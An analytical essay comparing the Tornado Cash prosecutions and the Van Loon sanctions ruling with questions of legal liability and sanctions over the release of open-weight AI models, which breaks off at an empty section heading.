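# The Tornado Cash cases as precedent for liability over open-weight AI models

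## Tornado Cash, the three cases and open-weight models

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, a program that hides the link between the sender and recipient of cryptocurrency. Alexey Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov launched it on the Ethereum blockchain in August 2019. Since May 2020 nobody, including its makers, has been able to change its core or switch it off, and people were still using it in 2026. Some users want ordinary financial privacy, while others are thieves. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and a US appeals court held that the government could not impose sanctions on the program's unchangeable code.

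The makers of Tornado Cash published working software that they could not take back, and strangers used it for crime. A developer who publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) is in a similar position, because anyone can copy the files and the developer cannot recall those copies. The relevance of the Tornado Cash rulings to that developer depends on how each technology works and what each court decided.

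### A deposit and a withdrawal

Ethereum is a public ledger, kept by a network of independent computers, in which people hold and transfer a currency called Ether. In *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit began its ruling on the sanctions by explaining how little privacy this leaves. The ledger permanently shows the sender's address, the recipient's address and the amount of every transfer. Addresses carry no names, but anyone who links an address to a person can then see that person's other transactions. Kevin Vitale, one of the six users who brought the case, turned to Tornado Cash after learning that someone had connected his cryptocurrency activity to his physical address. Another plaintiff, Tyler Almeida, wanted to donate to the Ukrainian war effort without attracting Russian hackers.

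Tornado Cash works through smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when set conditions are met. The most important of these are the pools, each of which takes deposits of one fixed size and pays out the same amount to whoever proves a deposit. The Ether pools use sizes of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 Ether (Court of East Brabant, 2024, judgment against Pertsev). Unusual amounts would make deposits traceable. If somebody paid in 73.4 Ether and 73.4 Ether came out a week later, cryptography could not hide the connection.

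Suppose Anna wants to move 100 Ether from an address known to be hers to a new one that nobody can connect with her. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency policy group, gives the fullest account of the steps in a brief for Pertsev's defence. The brief is partisan, but its description of a deposit and a withdrawal broadly matches what both courts found.

Anna's device first generates a long random number, the note, which she keeps secret. It then computes another number, the commitment, from the note. She can safely publish the commitment because nobody can work out the note from it. Anna sends her 100 Ether and the commitment to the 100-Ether pool, which adds the commitment to a list. Anyone watching the ledger can see Anna's address pay 100 Ether into Tornado Cash.

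Some days later, Anna wants to withdraw the money. She has to show that one of the deposits on the list is hers without revealing which one. To do this, her device computes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is, in effect, "I know the secret behind one of the commitments on this list." This is roughly like showing that her key opens one of a thousand identical locked boxes without letting anyone see which. A separate smart contract, the verifier, checks the proof.

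That alone would let Anna claim the same deposit more than once. Her device therefore derives another number from the note, called the nullifier, and the proof also shows that the nullifier belongs to that note. The pool stores every used nullifier and rejects repeats. Without the note, nobody can match a nullifier to a commitment. If these checks pass, the pool pays the 100 Ether to the new address without human approval.

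Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction, and Anna's new address is empty. If she funded it from her old address, she would recreate the link she is trying to hide. Many users therefore go through a relayer, an outside server that submits the withdrawal, pays the network fee, and deducts that fee and its own charge from the withdrawn amount. If the fee and the charge were 1 Ether each, 98 of the 100 Ether would reach the new address. The relayer never has custody of the money and cannot redirect it. Relayers are optional, and outsiders run them for profit. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) cites court documents showing that Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm that helped the US government build its case against Storm, operated one in 2022 to earn fees.

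Anna's privacy depends on how many other people use the pool. If she were its only user, anyone could link her deposit to her withdrawal. The Fifth Circuit explained that tracing gets harder with five users and far harder with thousands. Tornado Cash breaks the trail between deposit and withdrawal, but calling it a "mixer" is a little misleading because, as the Court of East Brabant noted, it does not actually mix the deposited coins.

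Both courts simplified one step. The American judges wrote that depositors "receive keys or a password", and the Dutch judges described the note as a receipt that the user gets. In Coin Center's account, Anna's own device makes the note, the commitment and the proof, although it does so by running software that the developers wrote. The difference matters because the Dutch conviction depended on whether Anna or the program does the hiding.

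Few users would have carried out these steps by hand. People usually went through the user interface, a website that anyone with some technical skill could bypass. The developers could change this website, but not the pools. Nobody asked for Anna's identity at the deposit or the withdrawal.

The pool works the same way whether she is a donor or a thief. The Court of East Brabant (Oost-Brabant in Dutch) found that 535,809 Ether from 36 hacks, worth about $1.2 billion, had gone into Tornado Cash. That count included only publicly known hacks that took more than $5 million. Without those limits, the total was $2.2 billion, almost 30% of all the Ether that users had deposited. The rest was not linked to any identified hack, though the court did not rule out that it included the proceeds of other crimes. The worst case was the theft of $625 million from the online game Axie Infinity by the Lazarus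 Group, a North Korean hacking organisation. Almost $450 million of it passed through the pools, according to the court's English summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*.

### Model weights and their release

An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model behaves as intended. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can sell access to the model, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses this term instead of "open source" because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code, and because the weights are what others need to repurpose a model.

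To release an open-weight model, a developer uploads its files, typically to Hugging Face, and attaches a licence. Hugging Face, a model repository, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Deleting the model's page later stops new downloads from that page but does not affect copies that others have already made.

Some people then retrain the model on new data, a process known as fine-tuning, which costs very little compared with the original training. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards such as trained refusals. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to flag the change. Other people redistribute the files, altered or not. Hosting companies run a model on their own machines and sell access to customers who could not run it themselves. Finally, a user types a request,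 perhaps for working malware. The licence may forbid this, but enforcement is weak. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but users in China allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway.

Releasing an open-weight model closely resembles publishing Tornado Cash, but the resemblance weakens after publication. A Tornado Cash pool is one program at one address that does the same thing for every user and that nobody can alter. A released model is a file that does nothing until somebody runs it, and anyone with a copy can change it. A crime committed with a model therefore involves more human decisions after release than one committed with a pool, and some of the people making those decisions will have removed the developer's safeguards.

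The record of harm differs as well. The Dutch judges considered 36 hacks. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. They worried that future models could help people of average expertise carry out cyberattacks or create new pathogens.

### The proceedings

Dutch and American prosecutors each brought a criminal case against Tornado Cash developers. In the third case, the civil suit *Van Loon*, users challenged the sanctions that the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) had placed on Tornado Cash. The dates below come from the judgments and, for Storm's case and the end of the sanctions, from the law firm Foley & Lardner.

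| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2019 | Tornado Cash goes live on Ethereum |
| 8 August 2022 | OFAC sanctions the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address |
| 10 August 2022 | Dutch authorities arrest Pertsev |
| 23 August 2023 | New York prosecutors announce the indictment of Storm and Semenov |
| 14 May 2024 | The Dutch court convicts Pertsev and sentences him to five years and four months |
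| 26 November 2024 | The Fifth Circuit rules against OFAC in *Van Loon* |
| March 2025 | OFAC takes Tornado Cash off the sanctions list |
| 6 August 2025 | A jury convicts Storm on one conspiracy count and deadlocks on two |
| December 2026: Pertsev | Out of detention, with his appeal pending |
| December 2026: Storm | Acquittal motion pending, with a retrial on two counts set for 26 April 2027 |
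| December 2026: *Van Loon* | The appeals ruling stands, and the sanctions are gone |

Neither criminal case is over. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024) reported that Pertsev appealed within two days, and he has been out of detention since early 2025. The appeal court had not announced a hearing date when lawyers discussed the case at Dutch Blockchain Week 2026. The panel's moderator hoped for 2027, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime*, an account by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group. A Dutch appeal can reopen the facts as well as the law, and the defence is contesting both. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal*, which draws on one attendee's recollection of a preparatory hearing, reports that Pertsev's lawyers asked to inspect Chainalysis's tracing software. They also challenged the evidence on how many people had used the website, which rested on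 123 records from a single relayer over one week.

In September 2025, Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. She heard argument in April 2026, and yyctrader reported in *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* that she signalled no quick decision. She had still not ruled in late August, when she moved the retrial to April 2027. Storm's co-defendant Semenov was still at large when Foley & Lardner wrote about the verdict.

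### Committing, helping and agreeing

Criminal law distinguishes between committing a crime, helping someone else commit it, and agreeing with others to commit it. For example, a thief might steal 100 Ether and send it through a pool to hide where it came from.

The thief is a perpetrator, someone who carries out the forbidden act. Under the Dutch provision in Pertsev's case, that act is concealing or disguising, for example, the origin, movement or owner of criminal proceeds. To convict a developer as a perpetrator, a court has to find that he did this too, even if he never held the coins and did nothing at the time of the withdrawal. Several people can also commit a crime jointly, which Dutch law calls co-perpetration. The Court of East Brabant required "a sufficiently close and conscious collaboration" between the participants. It convicted Pertsev as a co-perpetrator with his two fellow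 founders, reasoning that the program concealed the proceeds and that its makers were responsible for what it did.

Someone who aids a crime helps another person commit it, for example by lending tools or keeping watch, and his liability depends on whether he meant to help with that crime. A shopkeeper does not aid a burglary merely because a customer uses a crowbar from the shop. Dutch law lowers the maximum sentence for a helper by a third, while US federal law punishes him as if he had committed the crime himself. Neither Pertsev's conviction nor Storm's rests on aiding, although it seems the natural description of publishing a tool that strangers later abuse.

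Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, even if the crime never takes place. Prosecutors must prove that at least two people agreed and that the defendant knowingly joined them. Every count against Storm was for conspiracy, whether to launder money, violate sanctions or operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. When the charge concerns published software, the most likely co-conspirators are the other developers, since a developer may never communicate with the people who misuse the program.

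Somebody might download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and have it write an attack on a hospital's network. To charge the developer as a perpetrator, a prosecutor would have to treat the attack as the developer's own act, even though the attacker retrained the model and chose to run the result. A charge of aiding would depend heavily on what the developer knew and intended at release, because a developer who uploads a model and then leaves it alone gives no further help. Pertsev, by contrast, went on improving Tornado Cash until his arrest. For conspiracy, the prosecutor would need evidence that people inside the company had agreed on a criminal aim, and a shared decision to publish the model would not by itself show such an agreement.

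## What could not be changed, and what the makers still controlled

People often conflate three properties when they say that the makers of Tornado Cash, like the developer of a released AI model, have lost control of what they published. The first is that nobody can alter the code, so it will always do what it does today. The second is that the publisher cannot recall the copies, so the software stays available whatever the publisher later decides. The third is that nobody can monitor or refuse its use, so a criminal can run it as easily as anyone else.

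Software can have one of these properties and lack another. A developer that has released model weights cannot recall them, but anyone with a copy can modify it. Nobody could alter the Tornado Cash pools or shut them down, but anyone could see on the blockchain which addresses used them. The pools were only one part of Tornado Cash, and its makers kept a good deal of control over the other parts.

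### The ceremony of May 2020

For the first nine months the makers controlled the pools too. CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020) reported that they had held power over users' funds through a multi-signature wallet, an account that acts only when several keyholders approve. According to the judgment of the Court of East Brabant, each pool stored the address of an operator, and until May 2020 the operator could replace the verifier, the contract that checks withdrawal proofs. Because a pool pays out whenever the verifier accepts a proof, an operator could have emptied the pool by installing a verifier that accepted false proofs, or frozen it by installing one that rejected every proof.

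The team gave up this power in two steps, beginning with a trusted setup ceremony. The Block's *Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash completes its trusted set-up ceremony* (2020) explained that the kind of proofs Tornado Cash uses depend on a pair of cryptographic keys. Somebody has to generate the keys from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs and withdraw other people's deposits. In a ceremony, many participants each add random numbers and then destroy them, so a forger would need the numbers of every participant.

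L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash*, a technical profile by a group that analyses Ethereum projects, counts 1,114 contributions over ten days, 664 of them anonymous. Some people may have made more than one of the anonymous contributions, but this hardly matters because the keys are safe if even one participant really destroyed their numbers.

On 18 May 2020 the team updated the contracts and set the operator address to zero, an address to which nobody has the key. Since then nobody has been able to change the pools or their verifier. L2BEAT found in October 2026 that the pools had no administrator and could not be paused or upgraded, and it recorded no change to any critical contract since the May 2020 update. The Fifth Circuit later relied on the fact that nobody could change the pools when it ruled against the sanctions.

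Storm told CoinDesk that Tornado Cash was now "completely trustless and unstoppable". He thought the developers could no longer be held responsible for much, since the code executed itself. However, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network told CoinDesk for the same article that mixers such as Tornado Cash could count as money transmitters and therefore have legal obligations. The Dutch court later held that the makers could not use their lack of control as an excuse, because they had chosen it.

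### The website and the relayers

The user interface could still be changed. From May 2020 the website ran on the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a network where many computers can hold copies of the same file. IPFS identifies each version of the site by a fingerprint computed from its contents, and a readable name, tornadocash.eth, points to the fingerprint of the official version. Whoever controls that name decides which version most visitors see, but cannot delete older versions that other people have stored. The Court of East Brabant concluded that it was almost impossible to make the website inaccessible.

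The makers could still add a filter to the official version, and in April 2022 Tornado Cash announced one. A script on the website checked addresses against a list of sanctioned ones. A thief could get around it by first moving the coins to another address or by running an altered copy of the site, whose code was public. Pertsev said he had known beforehand that the filter would not stop hackers. A full identity check on the website would have caught more people, but not those able to contact the pools directly, which presumably includes anyone who can steal millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

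The website was therefore a poor place to stop thieves, although control of it was still valuable. L2BEAT warns that a compromised website can be used to steal users' assets, and says attackers exploited this in 2024. The pools worked correctly throughout. A pool accepts a valid proof whether it comes from the depositor or from somebody who has stolen the depositor's note.

The makers also wrote the software that outsiders used to run relayers. Pertsev published the first version and remained the software's most active developer, according to the Court of East Brabant. A relayer's operator could turn down a request, but the user could then try another relayer.

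In February 2022 Tornado Cash activated a new version of this system, an official list of relayers called the relayer registry. The court found that thieves had used relayers to withdraw coins stolen in at least two of the 36 hacks, including the Axie Infinity theft. Whoever controls the registry has some power over privacy. L2BEAT points out that a hostile change could remove every relayer from the list. This would make private withdrawals harder to arrange, but it could not stop anyone from withdrawing directly.

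### Voting with TORN

Until December 2020 the team controlled the parts that could still be changed. On 18 December the founders announced a plan to hand this control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body whose members vote with tokens, in this case called TORN. The founders created 10 million TORN. Anyone with at least 1,000 could propose a major change, and a proposal needed at least 25,000 votes to pass. That minimum has since risen to 100,000.

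Token holders can now vote to change the official website, the relayer registry, the TORN token and the router, a contract that deposits and withdrawals pass through by default. They cannot change an existing pool. If they wanted a different pool, they would have to adopt a new one and persuade people to use it, and the old one would keep running.

The Court of East Brabant did not accept that the founders had really handed over even these limited powers. The three founders and a couple of investors had received 30% of the tokens, or 3 million TORN. That was less than a majority, but few holders voted. In October 2026, L2BEAT counted 2.57 million TORN locked for voting, fewer than this group had received. The court also found that the team kept participation low by not announcing new proposals on public channels. At least once, the team made a change without consulting token holders. Pertsev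 himself said the team remained the main source of ideas and code.

This is good evidence that the founders still ran the changeable parts of Tornado Cash, but much weaker evidence that they controlled the laundering. Even if they had owned every TORN token, they could not have blocked a single deposit at the pools. The court recognised this limit and used it against Pertsev. It reasoned that because a vote could not change the core of the program, giving the vote to the community could not transfer responsibility for that core. By that logic, the 30% share was a supporting point, and the design decisions of 2019 and 2020 mattered more.

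The tokens also gave the founders an income from the project and, in the court's view, a financial interest in other people's use of it. A maker can have that interest without any power over the pools.

### A flaw that nobody can repair

On 6 December 2026 two researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reported that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system that Tornado Cash and other privacy applications rely on. Ethereum and ordinary wallets were safe.

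The weak component is BN254, the elliptic curve on which the security of Tornado Cash's proofs depends. Elliptic curves are mathematical structures used in much modern cryptography. An attacker who can break BN254 can forge a proof for a deposit he never made. The verifier will accept the forgery, the pool will pay him, and he can repeat this until the pool is empty.

Before the December warning, Zellic's *BN254 security level*, part of a security firm's assessment of another project, had already put the curve's strength at around 102 bits instead of 128. Each bit doubles the work an attack requires, so losing 26 bits makes an attack about 67 million times easier. An attack was still far beyond any existing computer, and Zellic saw no direct risk at the time, but the cryptocurrency Zcash had switched to a different curve because of the reduced security. The December warning was much more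 serious. Justin Drake, one of the two researchers, thought an attack was within reach of well-resourced adversaries, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026).

The pools held about 306,483 Ether, worth some $444 million, when the warning appeared. Users withdrew about 5,150 Ether in the first three hours, and CoinLab knew of no actual attack. Some other applications that use BN254 can upgrade after a vote, but no vote can stop Tornado Cash's pools from using the same verifier.

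TORN holders could put a warning on the website or adopt new pools that use a stronger curve. Under the current rules, a proposal needs five days of voting and two more of waiting before it takes effect. Depositors would still have to move their own money, and anyone who has lost their note cannot do so. The founders, token holders and depositors all have an interest in a repair, so any of them who held a hidden power over the pools would have good reason to use it now.

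Because nobody can change the contract, the makers can neither stop thieves nor protect honest depositors. In 2020 this protected users from the makers themselves, but it also meant that nobody could fix a flaw later found in the mathematics.

### A model release beside a pool

A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) gives a recent example. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. If it had published the weights, it could still have closed its own service, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

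Like the Tornado Cash update of May 2020, the release of a model's weights cannot be undone, but anyone who holds the weights can change their own copy. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in a released model, the developer could publish a corrected version, and a competent holder could retrain a copy without waiting for the developer. However, nobody could make other holders adopt the correction, and someone who found the flaw useful could keep the flawed version.

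| | Tornado Cash pool since May 2020 | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | Nobody can alter it | Any holder can alter their own copy |
| Recall | Nobody can take the pool down | The developer cannot recall downloaded copies |
| Where it runs | On Ethereum's shared network | On hardware that the user owns or rents |
| Monitoring | Anyone can see deposits and withdrawals, but not which belong together | The developer cannot see what people do with their own copies |
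| Refusal | The pool accepts anyone who follows its rules | Nobody can refuse a user who already has a copy, though a hosting company can refuse customers |
| Repair | Nobody can repair it, so depositors have to leave | The developer can offer a new version, and holders can ignore it |
| What the makers may still control | The website, the relayer registry and new pools, in part through votes | The download page, a hosted service, the licence and later versions |

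The pools run on a shared network, whose operators have a limited ability to refuse transactions. After the sanctions of August 2022, according to L2BEAT, many of the operators who assemble Ethereum's blocks left out transactions involving Tornado Cash. The pools kept working because a user needs only one operator willing to include the transaction. A model on somebody's own computer does not depend on outside operators.

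The controls in the last row of the table also work in different ways. The download page and a hosted service give the developer technical control, while a licence gives only a legal claim against someone who breaks its terms. That claim is useful only if the developer can find that person and a court will enforce it. Later versions offer more influence, because users who want better performance may move to a model with stronger safeguards, although those who want the old model's weaknesses will not.

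The makers of a mixer and the developer of a model both have full control before they publish, and both choose to give it up. A court can therefore ask what safeguards they should have built in beforehand. That question matters more for a mixer, because nobody could have removed a check written into the pools before May 2020, while a model's trained refusals last only until somebody fine-tunes them away. Even so, if the mixer had checked deposits against a list of known addresses, a thief might have evaded it by using a new one.

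Anyone could have copied Tornado Cash's public code, deleted such a check and launched a rival pool, but the new pool would have started empty and could not have hidden a thief's funds until other people deposited too. By contrast, a copied model works as well as the original from the first day, and removing its refusals does not require anyone else's cooperation.

Where the code runs may matter to a court deciding who committed a crime. Ethereum runs the pool's code exactly as its makers left it, whereas a downloaded model may contain a stranger's changes. The original developer's link to a crime is weakest if the crime would have failed without those changes.

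The makers also find out about misuse in different ways. Tornado Cash's makers could see on a public ledger when stolen Ether from publicised hacks entered the pools, though they could not block it. A model developer has no comparable record. Özcan and colleagues report that the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, acknowledges that misuse is difficult to monitor after release. For open-weight models, the Code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and information about risks for those who build on the model. Evidence of what a developer knew would then come mostly from its own tests and outside reports of misuse, unless it also ran a hosted version and could see the requests there.

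Developers differ widely in how much control they keep after releasing a model's weights. A researcher who uploads the weights, earns nothing from them and never touches them again keeps far less control than the Tornado Cash founders did. A company might release the weights, sell hosted access to the same model and publish a new version every few months. It has no more power than the researcher over copies that others have downloaded, but it can still deny customers hosted access and decide what to publish next.

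## Whether code nobody can control is property that can be sanctioned

The US Treasury did not need a conviction to act against Tornado Cash. Under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Once the Treasury has blocked property, nobody under US jurisdiction may use, buy or otherwise deal in it without a licence. The deciding question in *Van Loon* was whether a program that nobody controls is property.

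### The designation and the six users

OFAC acted under two of President Obama's executive orders, which blocked the property of anyone who gave material or technological support to North Korea's weapons programmes or to serious cyberattacks against the United States. It first listed Tornado Cash in August 2022. Three months later it issued a new listing that included 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO, its voting token holders. OFAC claimed that North Korea's Lazarus Group had passed stolen money through the software, but never that North Korea owned or controlled it.

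The ban applied to every American user, whatever their purpose. People with Ether in a pool had to ask OFAC for a licence to withdraw it. GitHub, the largest host of published source code, took down the project's pages, then restored them after OFAC explained in September 2022 that people could still work with the code.

Six users sued. Besides Kevin Vitale and Tyler Almeida, they included Joseph Van Loon, who wanted to run a blockchain service without attracting cyberattacks, and Nate Welch, who wanted to avoid harassment. OFAC could block the pools only if Tornado Cash was a foreign national or person, the pools were property, and Tornado Cash had an interest in them. The users disputed all three points. They also made constitutional claims, which they lost and did not pursue on appeal.

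In August 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for the Treasury on every point in *Joseph Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. It gave what the users called "heightened deference" to OFAC's definition of property, and it found that the DAO had an interest in the contracts because the DAO profited from them. At the time, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in June 2024, while the users' appeal was pending, so judges now have to find the best reading of a statute themselves.

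### The argument from ownership

Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, wrote for the three-judge panel that reversed the decision. His main argument has four steps:

1. IEEPA allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.
2. A thing is property only if somebody can own it.
3. Ownership requires some control over the thing, and one of its most essential parts is the right to exclude other people.
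4. Nobody can exclude anyone from an immutable pool.

The pools are therefore not property, and OFAC had no power to block them.

Congress did not define "property" in IEEPA, so Willett looked for its ordinary meaning in 1977. Dictionaries of the period defined it in terms of ownership, as the Supreme Court had done, and even the Treasury's brief quoted such a definition. The Treasury objected that ownership does not always mean absolute control. Willett agreed, but replied that ownership requires at least some control.

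He relied on the ceremony of May 2020 to show that nobody had control. He added, correctly, that the North Korean thieves could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

One objection is that Willett confused the right to exclude people with the practical power to do it. A songwriter, for example, owns the copyright in a song even though she cannot stop strangers from copying it. But she can ask a court to order a copier to stop, and no one has a comparable right over a pool. If a judge ordered Pertsev or Storm to keep a thief out, neither could obey.

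The Ether in the pools still has owners after the ruling, because depositors have a claim to their money. The Lazarus Group was under sanctions before OFAC listed Tornado Cash, so the government can still punish an American who knowingly deals with Lazarus, whether or not they use a mixer.

### Neither a contract nor a service

The Treasury also argued that the pools fit OFAC's own definition of property, a long list of examples that includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "services of any nature whatsoever". Willett replied that a person can own everything on the list, so the pools would fail OFAC's test too. He also reasoned that they were neither contracts nor services.

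Calling a program a "smart contract" does not make it a legal contract. The district court had nevertheless treated the pools as unilateral contracts, in which one side makes an open offer and the other accepts by doing something, as with a reward for finding a lost dog. It compared a pool to a vending machine, which offers a snack to anyone who puts in the money.

Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or take it away. A contract needs at least two parties, and a pool's user has no other party to contract with. He wrote that if the developers had ever made an offer, they revoked it when they gave up control.

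The point about revocation is weak. A pool still does exactly what its makers advertised, so they do not seem to have withdrawn their offer, and contract law recognises some offers that cannot be revoked. The absence of a second party is a more convincing argument, because if a pool failed to pay a user, the user would have nobody to sue for breaking a promise.

The Treasury described a service as a useful act done for someone else, usually for a fee, but Willett preferred a dictionary definition that requires human effort. He thought a pool was more like a tool for performing a service. Even if a pool did provide a service, he added, Tornado Cash would not own the pool, just as a client has a right to a lawyer's work without owning the lawyer.

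Human effort is a doubtful test of whether something is a service, since a bank still provides a service when its computers process a payment without human involvement. The bank differs from Tornado Cash because it runs the computers, can refuse a customer and is accountable for mistakes. Judge Willett's reasoning about control explains the result better than the dictionary definition of "service" does.

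*Loper Bright* freed the panel from deferring to OFAC's reading, but Willett found that the Treasury also lost under OFAC's own definition. The users could therefore have won under the old doctrine of deference if their judges had read that definition as he did. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* (2024) nonetheless credited *Loper Bright* in its subtitle with hamstringing OFAC's campaign against cryptocurrency laundering.

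### Fees for token holders

The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as an inventor profits from a patent, and OFAC lists patents and copyrights as property. Most withdrawals through a relayer generated a fee for TORN holders who had locked their tokens in the governance contract.

Willett answered that the fee came from the relayer registry, which the token holders could change, and not from the pools. He added that the Treasury had not shown that any foreign national had locked tokens to collect fees, or that Tornado Cash as an organisation received any. The Treasury had also left this justification out of the memorandum supporting its decision, and a US agency generally cannot defend a decision in court on grounds it did not give at the time.

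The registry and the pools are hard to separate economically. Nobody would pay a relayer if there were no pools to withdraw from, so the token holders profited indirectly from the pools. But profiting from something does not mean that anyone owns it. The fees would have given the Treasury a stronger argument that Tornado Cash had an interest in the pools, but the panel did not reach that question because it had already decided that the pools were not property.

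### What OFAC could still sanction

The panel ruled only on the immutable contracts. Willett accepted that somebody can own a changeable contract in some sense, since the developers could disconnect it and make it unusable. He took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could sanction. He distinguished the software from the "rogue persons and entities who abuse it", whom OFAC can still pursue.

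In August 2023 OFAC sanctioned Roman Semenov, one of Tornado Cash's founders, and it left him on the list when it removed Tornado Cash in March 2025. Freezing a person's bank account doesn't require deciding whether code is property.

Willett conceded that OFAC would now be unable to sanction some harmful technology. He thought Congress should decide whether to close that gap, because it had passed IEEPA long before the modern internet existed. Under the ruling, the developers had put the pools outside the statute by giving up control of them. The Dutch court refused to accept that same choice as an excuse for Pertsev.

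### The end of the sanctions

The panel sent the case back to Texas with instructions to rule for the users. The Treasury delisted Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025, before the judge there had done so. It called the delisting a discretionary decision after a review of new legal and policy issues, and did not concede that the sanctions had been unlawful. It then argued that the case was moot.

Judge Robert Pitman disagreed, because nothing would have stopped the Treasury from imposing the same sanctions again. On 28 April 2025 he declared the designation unlawful, set it aside and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it. This protected the users more than the delisting did, since an agency can usually reverse a delisting it chose to make.

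Coin Center, the policy group that later filed a brief for Pertsev, had brought its own case in Florida in October 2022. IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, and Coin Center argued mainly that an American who moves her own money between her own addresses does not deal in any foreigner's property, whatever software she uses. A federal judge ruled for the Treasury in October 2023, and Coin Center appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. After the delisting, both sides asked to end the case. In July 2025 the appeals court vacated the Florida ruling and ordered the case dismissed as moot, without deciding whether Coin Center was right.

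That unanswered argument matters for open-weight models, perhaps more than the one that won in *Van Loon*.

### A copy of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model that scored close to the best American models and cost much less to use. US officials accused Moonshot of training it on the output of an American model, a technique called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Uren 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot denied the accusation and released the weights on 27 July, as planned.

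An American company that has downloaded Kimi K3 to its own drives can delete that copy and stop everyone else from using it. The copy is therefore property under Willett's test, and the company cannot rely on his conclusion about the pools. However, the copy belongs to the company, and IEEPA covers it only if Moonshot or another foreign person still has an interest in it.

Copyright might give Moonshot a property interest in its published weights. Developers usually publish weights under a licence, which assumes that they have rights to license. If Moonshot owns a valid copyright, it can sue a company that breaks the licence terms, even though it cannot switch off that company's copy. Willett treated copyrights as ownable property, and OFAC's list of types of property includes them.

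Whether US copyright law protects model weights is unsettled. The law protects works by human authors, and an algorithm calculates the weights during training. Engineers choose the data and the method, but nobody picks the individual numbers. If there is no copyright, Moonshot has at most a contractual claim against people who accepted its licence.

How easily sanctions apply also depends on the licence. Newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). An American company with such an agreement would have a continuing contract with the developer, which sanctions could easily reach. A company using a free and permissive licence may never pay or even contact the developer. To stop that company from running its copy, the Treasury would have to argue that the developer's underlying copyright amounts to an interest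 in every copy. The argument is possible because OFAC defines "interest" very broadly, but it would be much harder to make than the case for freezing a bank account.

A developer could weaken the argument further by giving up all its rights in the weights. This would be the closest legal equivalent of the Tornado Cash ceremony, although every holder could still own and control their own copy.

Modified copies make the foreign interest harder to trace. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a later version hosted in Europe. If the startup changed the weights substantially, Moonshot's claim to the result would depend on copyright law, which the courts have not settled even for the original weights.

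### The company behind the model

Sanctioning Moonshot itself would be legally simpler, because a company can own bank accounts, trademarks, servers and contracts. If OFAC listed it, Americans could no longer pay it for hosted access, technical support or a negotiated licence. An American website that gave it an account and storage would probably have to close the account, which would remove the official download page. Other people could still upload their copies elsewhere, and models already on American computers would keep working.

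The orders against Tornado Cash show how OFAC might justify such a listing. They cover anyone who has "materially assisted" serious cyberattacks or provided technological support for them, without requiring OFAC to show that the supporter meant to help. One possible test case, cited by the House investigators, is the breach of several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OFAC would still have to argue that publishing a model for everyone materially assists each criminal who uses it, and that the attack threatened the United States. *Van Loon* does not settle whether those arguments would succeed, because the panel did not decide which people or organisations OFAC may list.

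An American developer would be much harder to sanction. IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, and a company owned entirely by Americans may have no property that the Treasury can block.

### The exemption for informational materials

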